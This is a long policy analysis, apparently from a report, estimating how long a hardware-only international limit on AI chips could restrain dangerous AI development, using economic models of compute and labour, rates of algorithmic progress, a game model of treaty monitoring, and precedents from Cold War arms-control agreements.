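Economists treat research as a product of two inputs, labour and compute, and ask how easily one can replace the other. With few chips, researchers might choose their experiments more carefully or stop unpromising ones early. A standard formula for research effort is

F = [γK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ)L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

Here K is research compute, L is labour and γ is the weight given to compute. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily researchers can replace one input with the other. If σ is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, and more labour can keep raising output without more chips. If σ is below 1, they are complements, and a shortage of compute limits output however much labour is added; at σ = 0, extra labour adds nothing without extra compute.

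*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimated σ from the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages over that period. If firms respond to such a change by buying far more compute per employee, compute and labor look like substitutes. This method gave σ = 2.58.

Their second version counts experiments instead of raw compute. It assumes that a useful experiment must be close in size to the firm's largest models, or at least grow in step with them. Those models grew faster than compute became cheaper, so each experiment became more expensive, yet the firms kept paying for them. With this measure, the estimate is σ = −0.10, which makes the inputs look like strong complements. The model rules out negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from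 zero.

The same 27 yearly observations support opposite answers, depending on whether researchers need large experiments. The data can hardly settle the matter. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute, so they assumed that every firm used one third as much compute for research as for training in every year. In the second version, they then used training compute to help explain a quantity they had calculated from training compute, which almost guarantees a close fit. The first version is also fragile, because its estimate fell to 0.89, just on the side of complements, when they calculated the price of compute differently.

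Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026). In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), Ho and Whitfill propose a better test, which would give research teams randomly chosen amounts of compute and compare their progress.

In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a rough research note, Tom Davidson considers whether AI systems could rapidly improve their own software on a fixed stock of chips. Sceptics cite an estimate of about 0.7 for σ in American manufacturing. With labour and compute weighted equally, even unlimited numbers of brilliant AI researchers would then speed up progress only about sixfold. Davidson finds this limit implausibly low and thinks σ for AI research is most likely between 0.83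 and 1.

Part of the argument is that factories are a poor comparison, because AI researchers can learn from smaller models, while a washing-machine manufacturer learns little from building smaller washing machines. More efficient methods also let the same chips run more experiments at a given level of capability. Davidson adds that the number of near-frontier experiments the world could run fell over about ten years, because the largest training runs grew faster than the supply of chips, yet algorithmic progress did not slow. This is good evidence against σ = 0, because at that value extra researchers could not have made up for the missing experiments. It is weaker evidence against a value such as 0.7, because the number of researchers was growing.

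Davidson was interested in adding labour while compute stays fixed, but the same formula can show what happens when compute falls and labour stays fixed. The table gives compute and labour equal weight and assumes the pace of discovery is proportional to research effort.

| Value of σ | Pace with a tenth of the compute | Pace with a hundredth of the compute |
|---|---|---|
| 2.58 (Whitfill and Wu, raw compute) | 46% | 35% |
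| 1 (top of Davidson's range) | 32% | 10% |
| 0.83 (bottom of Davidson's range) | 28% | 6% |
| About 0.7 (American manufacturing) | 24% | 4% |
| 0 (Whitfill and Wu, large experiments, rounded) | 10% | 1% |

A large cut in compute slows research in every row. The disagreement matters most for very deep cuts, where the remaining pace ranges from 1 to 35 percent. The formula is also least reliable there. With σ = 2.58, it implies that researchers with no chips would still work at 32 percent of their old pace, which is hard to believe in a field that depends on experiments.

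The bottom row applies only if researchers need experiments close in size to the largest models. A violator that wants a better small model can work with small experiments. If its chips and its target model both shrink a hundredfold, it can run as many experiments per model as before. Scarce chips therefore hold back new methods for very large models more than methods that make small models more capable.

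### From an idea to a proven method

The transformer example reconciles much of this evidence. Barnett found that its inventors needed little compute, while Gundlach and colleagues found that most of its benefit appeared at scales the inventors never tried. A cap of eight H100s would have allowed the invention but prevented anyone from discovering how valuable it was.

How much researchers can learn from small tests depends partly on how carefully they run them. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) trained models with 4 million to 34 million parameters and used them to predict the performance of one with 268 million. The small models were very sensitive to hyperparameters, the settings that researchers choose before training, such as how strongly the model adjusts to each batch of text. The researchers could not find a reliable pattern when they tried 4 or 16 combinations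 of settings at each size, but with 256 they could predict the larger model's performance accurately. The smallest models train in under an hour on one chip, so a search like this is practical.

They tested the approach on where to put the layers that keep a transformer's internal signals at a stable size, a question that had taken the field nearly three years to settle. Their experiments favoured the now standard answer and used about as much compute as training four or five models with a billion parameters each. At a common ratio of 20 word fragments of training text per parameter, that is around 6 × 10^20 FLOP. Sixteen H100s could do it in about ten hours at the speed assumed for the 2025 draft's cutoff, though it would take somewhat longer in practice because small models use chips less efficiently.

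This is a serious reason to doubt that scarce chips would stop research, although Lourie and colleagues knew the right answer in advance. They also found that predictions become unreliable far beyond the sizes tested. In the same case study, one way of fitting the curves suggested that the losing design would eventually win. Their method does not work for research on training data, because changing the data breaks the link between a model's measured error and its abilities.

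A misleading small test can lead to serious mistakes. Developers who followed the 2020 rule for balancing model size and text trained much larger models on too little text. Later researchers traced the rule's error partly to the small models it was based on.

A rough calculation shows how much compute it takes to avoid such mistakes. Suppose one in ten ideas that succeed in small tests also works at scale, and checking each idea takes 10^23 FLOP, a tenth of the largest run the 2025 draft would allow.

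| H100s available | Time to check one idea | Time to check ten ideas |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 72 days | 2 years |
| 1,000 | 28 hours | 12 days |
| 100,000 | 17 minutes | 3 hours |

A group with sixteen chips could collect promising ideas but would need about two years, on average, to find one that works at scale. The delay would give inspectors more time to find the group. A government would face hardly any delay if it had 100,000 hidden chips, or if it left the agreement and checked its untested ideas in its declared data centres.

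The violator might also look for different methods. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that researchers may have found so many methods suited to large models because they expected to have more compute every year. If compute stayed scarce for a long time, researchers would have more reason to look for methods that work well in small training runs. People could then do more with few chips than past discoveries suggest. Nobody knows how many such methods are left to find, because leading companies have had little reason to search for them.

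### When AI systems do the research

AI researchers would relieve a secret project's shortage of people, but they would also use some of its chips. In Whitfill and Wu's model, once AI can fully replace human researchers, the labour available is

L = H + A × K_inf / c

H is the number of human researchers, A is the efficiency of the methods, K_inf is the compute used to run AI researchers, and c is the compute each one needs. Each improvement in A lets the same chips run more AI researchers, who can look for the next improvement. If σ is below 1, the shortage of compute for experiments eventually limits what they can achieve.

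The agents working for one of OpenAI's heaviest users might occupy up to 120 H100s, according to the earlier estimate from the company's figures. A project with 1,000 hidden chips could support about eight such workloads if it ran no experiments, or four if it kept half its chips for experiments. More efficient agents would need fewer chips but would still compete with experiments for them. OpenAI already faces this trade-off. According to Cunningham and colleagues, it reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute devoted to AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

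Extra chips for agents may also stop helping quite soon. Cunningham and colleagues describe an experiment in which agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. They found some improvements cheaply, but progress roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run, including the cost of experiments. Human contributors kept finding improvements at an estimated $2,500 of labour for each 1 percent gain in speed. The agents' results came from a single run on one task, and newer agents may keep finding improvements for longer.

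Cunningham and colleagues also calculated what it would take for AI research to keep accelerating without growth in training compute or human staff. They found that each additional point on Epoch AI's capability index would have to make research at least 15 percent more productive. In a survey, Anthropic's staff said Claude made them about four times as productive. Anthropic's models had gained 16 points since early 2025, when the benefit was close to zero, so a fourfold gain works out to about 9 percent per point. That is below the threshold, and the fourfold figure is probably too high. At 9 percent, methods would still improve under a hardware freeze, but more slowly each year. Cunningham and colleagues expect the figure to rise as models become more capable, and do not rule out that it will soon pass 15 percent.

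## How long a hardware-only limit would last

In a hardware-only regime, governments can enforce limits on chips but not on research. Such a regime would work only until better training methods made a dangerous training run possible on a cluster too small for inspectors to find.

### The time until a dangerous run can be hidden

Let C_danger be the FLOP needed to train a dangerous model with the methods available on the day of the freeze. Let C_hidden be the FLOP that an undiscovered cluster can perform in a year, and g the factor by which methods become more efficient each year. After t years, the dangerous run needs C_danger / g^t. It fits on the hidden cluster once that figure has fallen to C_hidden, which gives

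t = ln(C_danger / C_hidden) / ln(g)

This example assumes that training a dangerous model takes 10^28 FLOP, though nobody knows the true figure. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts the largest training runs so far at probably more than 10^26 FLOP, so the assumed figure is up to a hundred times higher. The example also assumes that inspectors miss 1,000 H100s. Each can in theory perform about 10^15 operations per second, so at 40 percent utilization the cluster performs about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP in a year. At first, the dangerous run needs nearly 800 times that much. The table shows how many years pass before the run is small enough for this cluster and for two others.

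| Hidden cluster | g = 3 | g = 10 | g = 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 H100s | 9.8 | 4.7 | 2.6 |
| 1,000 H100s | 6.1 | 2.9 | 1.6 |
| 100,000 H100s | 1.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 |

The owner would then need another year to carry out the run.

An error in C_danger has a limited effect on how long the regime would last. If the true figure were ten times higher, the regime would last 2.1 years longer at g = 3 but only seven months longer at g = 60.

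The formula also gives the time added by the freeze on chips. If the hidden stock doubled every year instead of staying constant, the denominator would be ln(g) + ln(2). At g = 3, the 1,000-chip cluster would then be large enough after 3.7 years instead of 6.1, so the freeze adds 2.4 years. At g = 60, it adds only about three months.

### Where the range of 3 to 60 comes from

Barnett's *The Closing Window* cites estimates of g from 3 to 60. The low figure comes from a 2024 study of pretraining, which Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models* summarises. The high one comes from Scher's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), which measures catch-up, or how quickly developers learn to reproduce a capability with less compute after somebody has reached it. Two newer works help explain the gap. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*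 (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) analyses 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. Epoch AI reviewed the existing estimates in early 2026 and added a best guess.

| Source | What it measures | Yearly gain |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2024 study | Compute for a given accuracy in pretraining, 2012–2023 | 3 |
| Mertens and colleagues | Progress shared by all developers | About 3.4 |
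| Mertens and colleagues | Least compute with which a major developer reached a modest test score | About 6 |
| Mertens and colleagues | The same, including small developers | About 60 |
| Epoch AI, 2026 review | Best guess for all training, including the stages after pretraining | 10 |
| Scher | Least compute used to reach each of 12 test scores, 2023–2025 (median) | 16 |
| Scher | The same (weighted average) | 57 |

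Mertens and colleagues report total gains of 7.5-fold, 50-fold and about 8,000-fold. The yearly figures in the table assume that the first gain took 20 months and the other two took 26. Estimates from their data alone span nearly the whole published range, depending on whether one measures the progress everyone shares or the most efficient model anyone has built.

All these estimates are uncertain. The 2024 study has a 95 percent range of 1.5 to 64, and Epoch AI gives an 80 percent range of 2 to 50 for its best guess. Several other estimates fall near 3, but they do not all measure the same thing. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), for example, lists one based on the falling price of using open models, which reflects the cost of running a model rather than training it.

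Scher's higher figure depends heavily on one test score, for which the compute needed fell at a rate of 30,000-fold a year, measured over only seven months. Without that score, the weighted average drops from 57 to about 25. A critic also pointed out that developers tune newer models to do well on popular tests, which makes progress look faster than it is, but agreed that 3 is too low for catch-up. As a check, Scher compared two models from the Chinese company Alibaba. The newer one came out seven and a half months later, took about a tenth of the compute and performed better, a rate of about 40-fold a year. Scher's overall guess for catch-up is 20, with an 80 percent range of 2 to 200.

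Catch-up is probably the wrong measure for the first dangerous model. Part of it comes from training small models to imitate larger ones, and Epoch AI notes that this lowers the cost of existing capabilities but does not by itself reach higher ones. If nobody had trained a dangerous model before the freeze, a secret project would have no such model to imitate. Its progress would depend more on the slower kinds of improvement, and a value of 60 for g would be too pessimistic. But if a company had already trained such a model, the fast rates would apply, and a thief could steal the model instead of training one.

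### How far a shortage of chips would slow progress

All these rates come from years when compute was growing. If a chip shortage halves the pace of research, ln(g) halves and the time doubles. A yearly gain of 3 becomes 1.7, and a gain of 10 becomes 3.2. The table applies this to the hidden cluster of 1,000 H100s.

| Yearly gain before the freeze | Years at full pace | Years at half the pace | Years at a tenth of the pace |
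|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6.1 | 12 | 61 |
| 10 | 2.9 | 5.8 | 29 |
| 60 | 1.6 | 3.3 | 16 |

How long the limit would last depends more on how much a scarcity of compute slows research than on the disputed past rates. Moving from g = 3 to g = 60 shortens the time by a factor of less than four, while slowing research to a tenth of its pace lengthens it tenfold. The earlier estimates of how easily labour can replace compute imply that, with a tenth of the compute, research would continue at 10 to 46 percent of its pace. A freeze that only stopped the world's stock of chips from growing would be milder than such a cut.

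Small-scale experiments support a low value. The gains Gundlach and colleagues found in small models amount to at most about 1.5-fold a year. At that rate, the limit in the example would last about 16 years. But a cluster of 1,000 H100s is far larger than anything in those experiments, so its owner could also use some methods that help only at scale.

Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which new methods improve a model only as long as developers have enough compute to exploit them. In that case, once compute stops growing, capabilities eventually stop improving too, however many discoveries researchers make. A dangerous run might then never fit on the hidden cluster.

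The formula also assumes that g stays constant. With a fixed number of people and chips, it would normally fall, because researchers find the easiest improvements first. AI systems that do research could offset this. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, calculates when they would do more than offset it. Progress on fixed chips speeds up only if each doubling of cumulative research more than doubles two quantities:

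- the amount of research labour that AI supplies with a given stock of chips;
- the most research that people and AI could do together if AI labour were unlimited, which rises as AI learns to perform more of the tasks.

Tadepalli estimates that a doubling of research doubles the first quantity 1.07 times and the second 3.45 times. The 1.07 estimate is so close to the borderline that progress accelerated in 49 percent of simulations. Progress never accelerated in the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency gains, but it accelerated in 85 percent of the fifth with the fastest gains.

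A constant g corresponds to a value of exactly 1, so the formula is close to Tadepalli's central estimate but could be wrong in either direction. Without AI researchers, the formula would greatly overstate progress. If the value is 1 and methods had been improving threefold a year, research effort must also have tripled every year. If effort then stayed at its final level, methods would become about eight times as efficient in six years, rather than 800 times. Tadepalli's model leaves out the compute that researchers need for experiments and training runs, which a hardware freeze would also limit, so the 49 percent figure is probably too high for a world with a freeze.

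### Progress that governments could not undo

Barnett examines 15 developments that could leave governments unable to restrain AI, and rates how hard each would be to reverse. Losing track of existing chips would be "difficult" to reverse, while continued algorithmic progress would be "almost impossible".

Barnett expects compute limits to become unworkable eventually if methods keep improving, such as when a single consumer graphics card is enough. In the worked example, one H100, which is more powerful than a consumer card, would be enough after 12 years at g = 3, six years at g = 10 and about three years at g = 60.

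Barnett concludes that governments would probably need some restrictions on research to restrain AI for more than a few months. This is much shorter than 6.1 years because Barnett has a stricter goal. The formula gives the time until one particular danger becomes easy to hide, while Barnett asks how long governments could hold back AI progress. Every three months, methods become about 30 percent more efficient at g = 3 and nearly three times as efficient at g = 60. Without research limits, a government that wanted capabilities to stand still would therefore see them rise almost immediately.

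Two of Barnett's other concerns suggest that the formula may overestimate how long a hardware-only limit would last. Researchers are learning to train one model across several distant clusters. If ten hidden clusters of 1,000 chips each could work together as well as one cluster of 10,000, the time at g = 3 would fall from 6.1 years to four. Barnett also stresses that nobody knows how to recognise the point of no return in advance. Once somebody has trained a dangerous model, a few chips may be enough to run it, and its owner could hardly prove to other governments that every copy was gone. Governments would therefore have to add research limits well before the calculated date.

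### Gan's agreement clock

An agreement can also end because monitoring becomes too expensive, even if inspectors can still catch violators. Gan models this for a three-year pause between a leading country and a follower that is six months behind. If the follower secretly resumes development while the leader stays paused, it catches up after 12 months. This period is the response window, w, after which discovering the violation no longer helps.

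Inspectors discover a secret advance at an average rate of m findings per month, so their chance of discovering it in time is 1 − e^(−mw). With the payoffs given earlier (2.5 for obeying, 3.2 for cheating successfully and 1.0 for an open race), obeying is at least as good as cheating if

2.5 ≥ (1 − e^(−mw)) × 1.0 + e^(−mw) × 3.2

Rearranging gives the amount of monitoring needed for deterrence:

m ≥ ξ/w, where ξ = ln[(3.2 − 1.0) / (2.5 − 1.0)] = 0.383

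ξ measures how tempting it is to cheat. Halving the window doubles the monitoring required.

Each country must also prefer the agreement to an open race. The agreement raises its payoff by 1.5 (2.5 − 1.0), so it will refuse if monitoring lowers its payoff by more than that. Gan assumes that monitoring lowers each country's payoff by 27 × m, so m can be at most 1.5/27, or 0.0556. Both conditions can hold only if the window is at least 0.383/0.0556 = 6.89 months.

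During the pause, both countries keep installing chips. Gan assumes that their computing power doubles every six months. This is close to the seven-month doubling time that Epoch AI found for global AI capacity, which is listed in 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026). The follower stays just as far behind, but the later it cheats, the more chips it can use to catch up.

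| Months since the pause began | Response window (months) | Monitoring needed (m) | Most that countries will pay for (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.032 | 0.056 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.037 | 0.056 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.045 | 0.056 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.054 | 0.056 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.067 | 0.056 |

The window falls below 6.89 months at month 18.9. After that, inspectors could still deter cheating, but both countries would rather race than pay for the monitoring. Halving the cost of monitoring would extend the agreement to month 31.8, and doubling it would prevent the agreement from starting. If the leader needs a month to restart its own programme after discovering a violation, the agreement lasts only until month 14.8. If the follower is six months behind but has as many chips as the leader, it catches up in 4.4 months, which is too quick for any agreement at the assumed cost.

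Gan chose the payoffs and the cost of monitoring for illustration, so month 18.9 is not a forecast. The result also depends on treating a temporary lead as decisive. In Gan's simulation, a leader that stayed paused for all three years would be overtaken but would still be first to build AI that surpasses human experts in every field. The more general finding is that a pause can become less stable even when neither side has moved ahead.

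### What a hardware freeze would change in Gan's model

Gan's window shrinks because research capacity keeps growing. If a freeze held the number of chips constant, a country that cheated in month 24 would have no more computing power than one that cheated on the first day. The window would stay at 12 months or slightly more, well above 6.89 months, so the agreement would not expire because of a shrinking window. A freeze would also avoid the build-up of chips that could make a race extremely fast if the agreement collapsed. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* argues that AI 2040's main proposal carries this danger.

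Secret research could shorten the window instead. In Gan's model, the compute available for research quadruples each year. If methods became four times as efficient each year, the effect would be about the same even with a fixed number of chips, assuming the gain applies to research as well as to large training runs. The agreement would then again end around month 19. By a rough conversion that is not Gan's, it would end around month 24 if methods improved threefold a year, month 11 if they improved tenfold, and month 6 if they improved sixtyfold. These rates come from the whole industry, so a small secret team would probably make slower progress.

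Hidden research also makes it harder for the watching government to judge how long its window is. The government can see chip stocks grow in the inspectors' records and plan for a shorter window, but those records don't show whether its rival has secretly improved its methods. It may therefore pay for monitoring suited to a 12-month window when it has only six months.

Under a hardware-only regime, much of the research might be legal and published. Governments could then track its progress, but the follower would also learn from the leader. Gan attributes 81 percent of the follower's initial progress to this learning. Halving its rate lengthens the window by 2.9 months, while halving the growth of the follower's research capacity adds only 1.3. These figures suggest that protecting research methods would help more than slowing the follower's chip purchases, although Gan does not consider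 how feasible or costly either would be.

### The estimate of 15 to 30 years

In the online debate about the AI Futures Project's AI 2040, one participant was much more optimistic about limiting chips alone. They proposed heavily restricting the supply of compute and letting research continue at the slower pace that would result. They thought this might gain 15 to 30 years in many possible futures. Another participant considered the idea one of about five plans that could compete with the scenario's own.

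The participant gave no calculation, but the formula shows what such an estimate requires. For the cluster of 1,000 hidden chips to remain too small for 15 years, methods must improve by no more than about 56 percent a year. For 30 years, the limit is about 25 percent. If methods improved threefold a year before the freeze, scarce compute would have to slow research to 41 percent of its former pace for the limit to last 15 years, or 20 percent for 30 years. If they improved tenfold a year, the figures are 19 and 10 percent. Published estimates for a deep cut in compute include slowdowns this large, but a freeze that left today's large data centres running might not slow research that much.

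The estimate also assumes that few chips are missing. If a government had hidden 100,000 H100s, the regime would last 15 years only if methods improved by no more than 15 percent a year, and 30 years only if they improved by no more than 7 percent. Epoch AI estimates that 660,000 H100 equivalents have been smuggled into China, which makes this a serious weakness, even if some of those chips wear out before the methods are good enough.

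Optimists and pessimists also disagree about sudden breakthroughs. A participant in *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* argued that researchers have rarely found dramatic improvements that work with far less compute than leading models use, and saw no reason for such improvements to become more common under the scenario's plan. A critic of AI 2040 expected that researchers, if still free to share their ideas, would find a way to make AI superhuman on modest hardware.

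A breakthrough shortens a long estimate by more years than a short one, because the long estimate assumes slower progress. If better methods normally cut the compute needed by a factor of g each year, a jump that cuts it by a factor of J removes ln(J)/ln(g) years. A jump as large as the transformer's estimated 7.2-fold gain would remove 1.8 years if methods were otherwise improving threefold a year. If scarcity had slowed progress to the 56 percent a year assumed in the 15-year estimate, the same jump would remove 4.4 years, and a hundredfold jump would remove more than ten.

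AI systems that do research could undermine the estimate of 15 to 30 years more gradually, so the estimate is most plausible if governments restrict chips before such systems can do most of the research.

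## Past agreements that limited only what could be seen

Governments have often limited only the weapons they could monitor, and an AI agreement that covered only hardware would follow the same pattern. Under past agreements, countries usually shifted their efforts to whatever remained legal or hidden. Some of the agreements were still worth having, mostly because the harm governments wanted to prevent came from the weapons they could monitor.

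### Battleships and what replaced them

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 capped the total tonnage of capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers) that the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy could each have. No new capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns larger than 16 inches. The treaty had no inspectors, but Coe and Vaynman explain that spies and newspapers were enough to monitor compliance, because shipyards took years to build a capital ship and usually worked in the open. A slightly overweight ship might escape notice, but the British Admiralty thought small excesses would hardly matter.

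The great powers also discussed limits on armies and air forces, but agreed on none. A country with conscription could expand its army quickly, and a factory that made airliners could switch to bombers. Allied officials had supervised German disarmament after the First World War closely enough to tell civil from military aviation, so verification was possible. Britain refused such supervision, partly because inspectors would have seen how low its military stocks had fallen. France relied on a British guarantee against German attack, and British ministers feared that the French would stop believing in it if they found out.

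Navies shifted their effort to smaller ships and better equipment. The 1922 Washington Naval Treaty limited each cruiser to 10,000 tons but did not limit the number of cruisers, so the navies competed in building ships of about that size. In 1930 the London Naval Treaty capped total cruiser tonnage for Britain, the United States and Japan. Japan meanwhile developed an oxygen-fuelled torpedo whose range its enemies understood only after the Pacific war had begun. The United States had ruled out direct limits on military aircraft because nobody could verify where civilian industry ended and military industry began, and by 1941 aircraft were sinking battleships.

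The treaties saved money. Coe and Vaynman find that the great powers spent less on large warships for over a decade, even as they kept arming in other ways. Maurer (2018) points out in *The Purposes of Arms Control* that Germany and Japan cheated on their naval commitments. Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would leave the Washington treaty, which expired at the end of 1936.

A chip freeze could save money in the same way, since chips and data centres are the most expensive part of AI development. But saving money is not its main purpose, and secret improvements would matter more than they did at sea, because a better training method can make every chip its owner has more productive, whereas a better torpedo improved only the ships that carried it.

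### Nuclear tests underground

In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) reports that Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year and Washington wanted seven. The inspections mattered because seismologists could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake. A country might also muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large cavity. Opponents of a ban assumed that muffling would be easy, while supporters stressed how hard it would be and what a country would risk if caught. Daley argues that scientific evidence could narrow the dispute but could not settle how much risk a government should accept.

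The negotiators left underground tests out of the treaty signed that August, which banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The two countries then moved their testing underground. The United States conducted more than 800 underground tests during the Cold War and the Soviet Union nearly 500, most of them after 1963. Weapon designers used the tests to develop new warheads, including ones small enough for a missile to carry several.

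The treaty therefore did little to slow the arms race, but it greatly reduced radioactive fallout, which had caused much of the public opposition to testing. France and China did not sign, and continued testing in the atmosphere until 1974 and 1980 respectively. With less fallout, the public had less reason to demand a complete ban, and governments did not conclude one until 1996. A freeze on chip factories could similarly reassure people enough that governments would feel little pressure to restrict AI research.

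The 1963 treaty could solve the fallout problem without banning underground tests, because they released far less radioactivity into the air. An AI agreement that covered only declared data centres would not remove the danger in the same way, because a model trained in secret could be just as dangerous.

### Launchers and warheads

In 1972, SALT I, the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks agreement, froze the number of American and Soviet long-range missile launchers. Each side would check the other with its own satellites and other national technical means. The agreement, reprinted by the Aerospace Corporation (2021), forbids both sides from interfering with these means or impeding them through deliberate concealment. Under its terms, neither side has to change its current construction or assembly practices.

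Satellite photographs could show how many silos and submarines a country had, but not how many warheads were inside each missile. The agreement did not limit warheads, and engineers had learned to put several on one missile and aim each at a different target. The table shows how this had changed American forces by the late 1970s. It assumes ten warheads on each Poseidon missile, a typical load, and counts each older Polaris missile as one warhead because it could attack only one target.

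| American missiles | Launchers | Warheads with one per missile | Warheads after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minuteman III, on land | 550 | 550 | 1,650 |
| Other land-based missiles | 504 | 504 | 504 |
| Poseidon, on submarines | 496 | 496 | 4,960 |
| Polaris, on submarines | 160 | 160 | 160 |
| Total | 1,710 | 1,710 | 7,274 |

SALT I stopped the growth in launchers, but the number of warheads rose more than fourfold. In the formula for effective compute, launchers correspond to C, which was frozen, and warheads per launcher correspond to A, which rose from 1 to 4.3. The Soviet Union began fitting its own missiles with several warheads a few years after the United States, and the number of targets each side could destroy kept rising.

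Difficult verification only partly explains why the two countries did not ban missiles with several warheads. Satellites, ships and radar could track missile flights, so a ban on testing these missiles might have worked. In 1970 the United States proposed a ban that included on-site inspections, and the Soviet Union proposed a ban on production that still allowed tests. Neither side would accept the other's proposal, and both countries' armed forces wanted the weapon. Henry Kissinger, who had overseen the American side of the talks, said in 1974 that he wished he had thought through the consequences more carefully.

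Negotiators later found a way to limit missiles with several warheads without looking inside them. Under the SALT II treaty of 1979, if either side had tested a type of missile with several warheads, every missile of that type counted as carrying several. The treaty never entered into force, but both countries broadly kept to its limits until 1986. Inspectors could apply a similar rule to AI by assuming that a developer uses its best known method on all its chips. But they would need to know that the method exists, and a training method, unlike a missile, can be tested indoors.

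The American increase took most of a decade, and a missile could physically carry only so many warheads. If training methods improved threefold a year, they would produce an equal gain in about 16 months, and nobody knows how far they could improve.

### How better monitoring widened the limits

An agreement that at first limits only what governments can see may later cover more. SALT I was similar to an American proposal of 1964 to freeze missile forces, but the talks of the 1960s failed and SALT I succeeded. Coe and Vaynman attribute the difference to better satellites.

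The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 went further by eliminating a class of missiles that satellites could not reliably follow. The missiles were small and travelled on mobile launchers, sometimes at night. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere". The Soviet Union refused, and American officials eventually realised they did not want Soviet inspectors in their most sensitive factories either.

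A later American proposal allowed inspectors at only one production site. A sensor there would show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of permitted missiles. Both governments accepted this arrangement knowing it would miss some violations. The treaty lasted until 2019, when the United States withdrew after accusing Russia of deploying a banned missile.

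Seismologists made similar progress on nuclear tests. An international group of scientists spent two decades developing and testing ideas that negotiators then used in the 1996 test ban. Daley cites this work as evidence that technical cooperation can come before political agreement, but warns that AI would leave much less time.

Verification is harder to sustain for AI than it was for missiles and explosions, because the clusters inspectors must find keep getting smaller as training methods improve. Missiles and explosions did not become much harder to detect each year, so inspectors could detect more of them as instruments improved. For AI, instruments would have to improve as fast as training methods just to keep the same coverage.

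### Research up to the first field test

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty is the closest precedent for limiting hardware while leaving research free. The United States and the Soviet Union signed it with SALT I in May 1972 because each feared a race to build defences against the other's missiles. The treaty allowed each country two defensive sites, later reduced to one. According to the Department of State, it also prohibited developing, testing or deploying defences based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers. The two countries could test permitted systems only at agreed sites.

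The treaty banned "development" of some systems, so officials had to decide where development began. Gerard Smith, the chief American negotiator, told the Senate Armed Services Committee in 1972 that the ban applied once a prototype or rough working model moved from the laboratory to field testing. He explained that national technical means would have trouble verifying anything earlier. The Heritage Foundation's *U.S.-Soviet Arms Accords Are No Bar to Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative*, written to defend President Reagan's missile defence programme, also gives field testing as the boundary under a restrictive reading, though it favours a more permissive one.

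Defense Secretary Melvin Laird and his deputy, David Packard, had another reason to keep research legal. They believed American electronics and computing would eventually produce a far better defence than the Soviet Union could build. According to Maurer, their opponents wanted a complete ban on missile defences, which would have been easier to verify because it would also have stopped component testing. Laird and Packard accepted a higher risk of Soviet cheating so that American engineers could continue their work.

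Secrecy about research made the ABM Treaty less clear. *The ABM Treaty, New Technology and the Strategic Defense Initiative* (Harbour, 1989) describes instructions from August 1971 for American negotiators to keep open the possibility of testing new land-based systems, such as lasers, without advertising the loophole. Negotiators on each side tried to learn about the other's laser research without revealing their own. The National Security Archive's *The Secret History of The ABM Treaty, 1969-1972* confirms that research and development on land-based lasers remained legal.

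The unclear record led to a dispute in October 1985, when Reagan's national security adviser announced that the treaty allowed development and testing of defences based on new physical principles, even in space. Harbour finds this reading poorly supported. In 1971, for instance, a Soviet negotiator had agreed that the ban on mobile systems covered future components as well as existing ones. Congress refused to pay for tests that went beyond the stricter reading. Both sides in the American debate still agreed that laboratory research, which Harbour calls unverifiable, was legal.

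For 30 years neither country built a nationwide missile defence, but the treaty deserves only part of the credit. Harbour observes that neither side had fully tested a space-based system by the late 1980s, but adds that such a test would have been extremely difficult. Research continued, and by the late 1990s many American supporters of missile defence thought the technology was ready. Russia refused to amend the treaty, and in December 2001 the United States announced that it would withdraw. Maurer regards this as the outcome officials like Laird had wanted, since the treaty had held back the Soviet Union while American technology improved.

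A limit on visible testing lasted three decades without a research ban, which is encouraging for a hardware-only regime. The limit held partly because nobody could rely on a missile defence that had never been tried against a missile. Large training runs are a similar test for compute-dependent innovations, which researchers cannot prove in small models. But if a method already works on a few chips, its inventors can test and use it in the same room, without a visible field test.

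Leaving an AI agreement would also bring results faster than leaving the ABM Treaty did. The United States still had to build interceptors and radars after it withdrew, but a government with untested training methods would already have the data centres to run them.

### The secret Soviet biological programme

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons, but it has no inspectors. The Soviet Union signed it and then greatly expanded its weapons programme. In the early 1970s it set up Biopreparat, an organisation that appeared to do civilian medical research. Tens of thousands of people worked in dozens of facilities on agents such as anthrax, plague and smallpox. Ken Alibek, formerly Biopreparat's first deputy director, estimated that the whole programme employed about 60,000 people at its peak.

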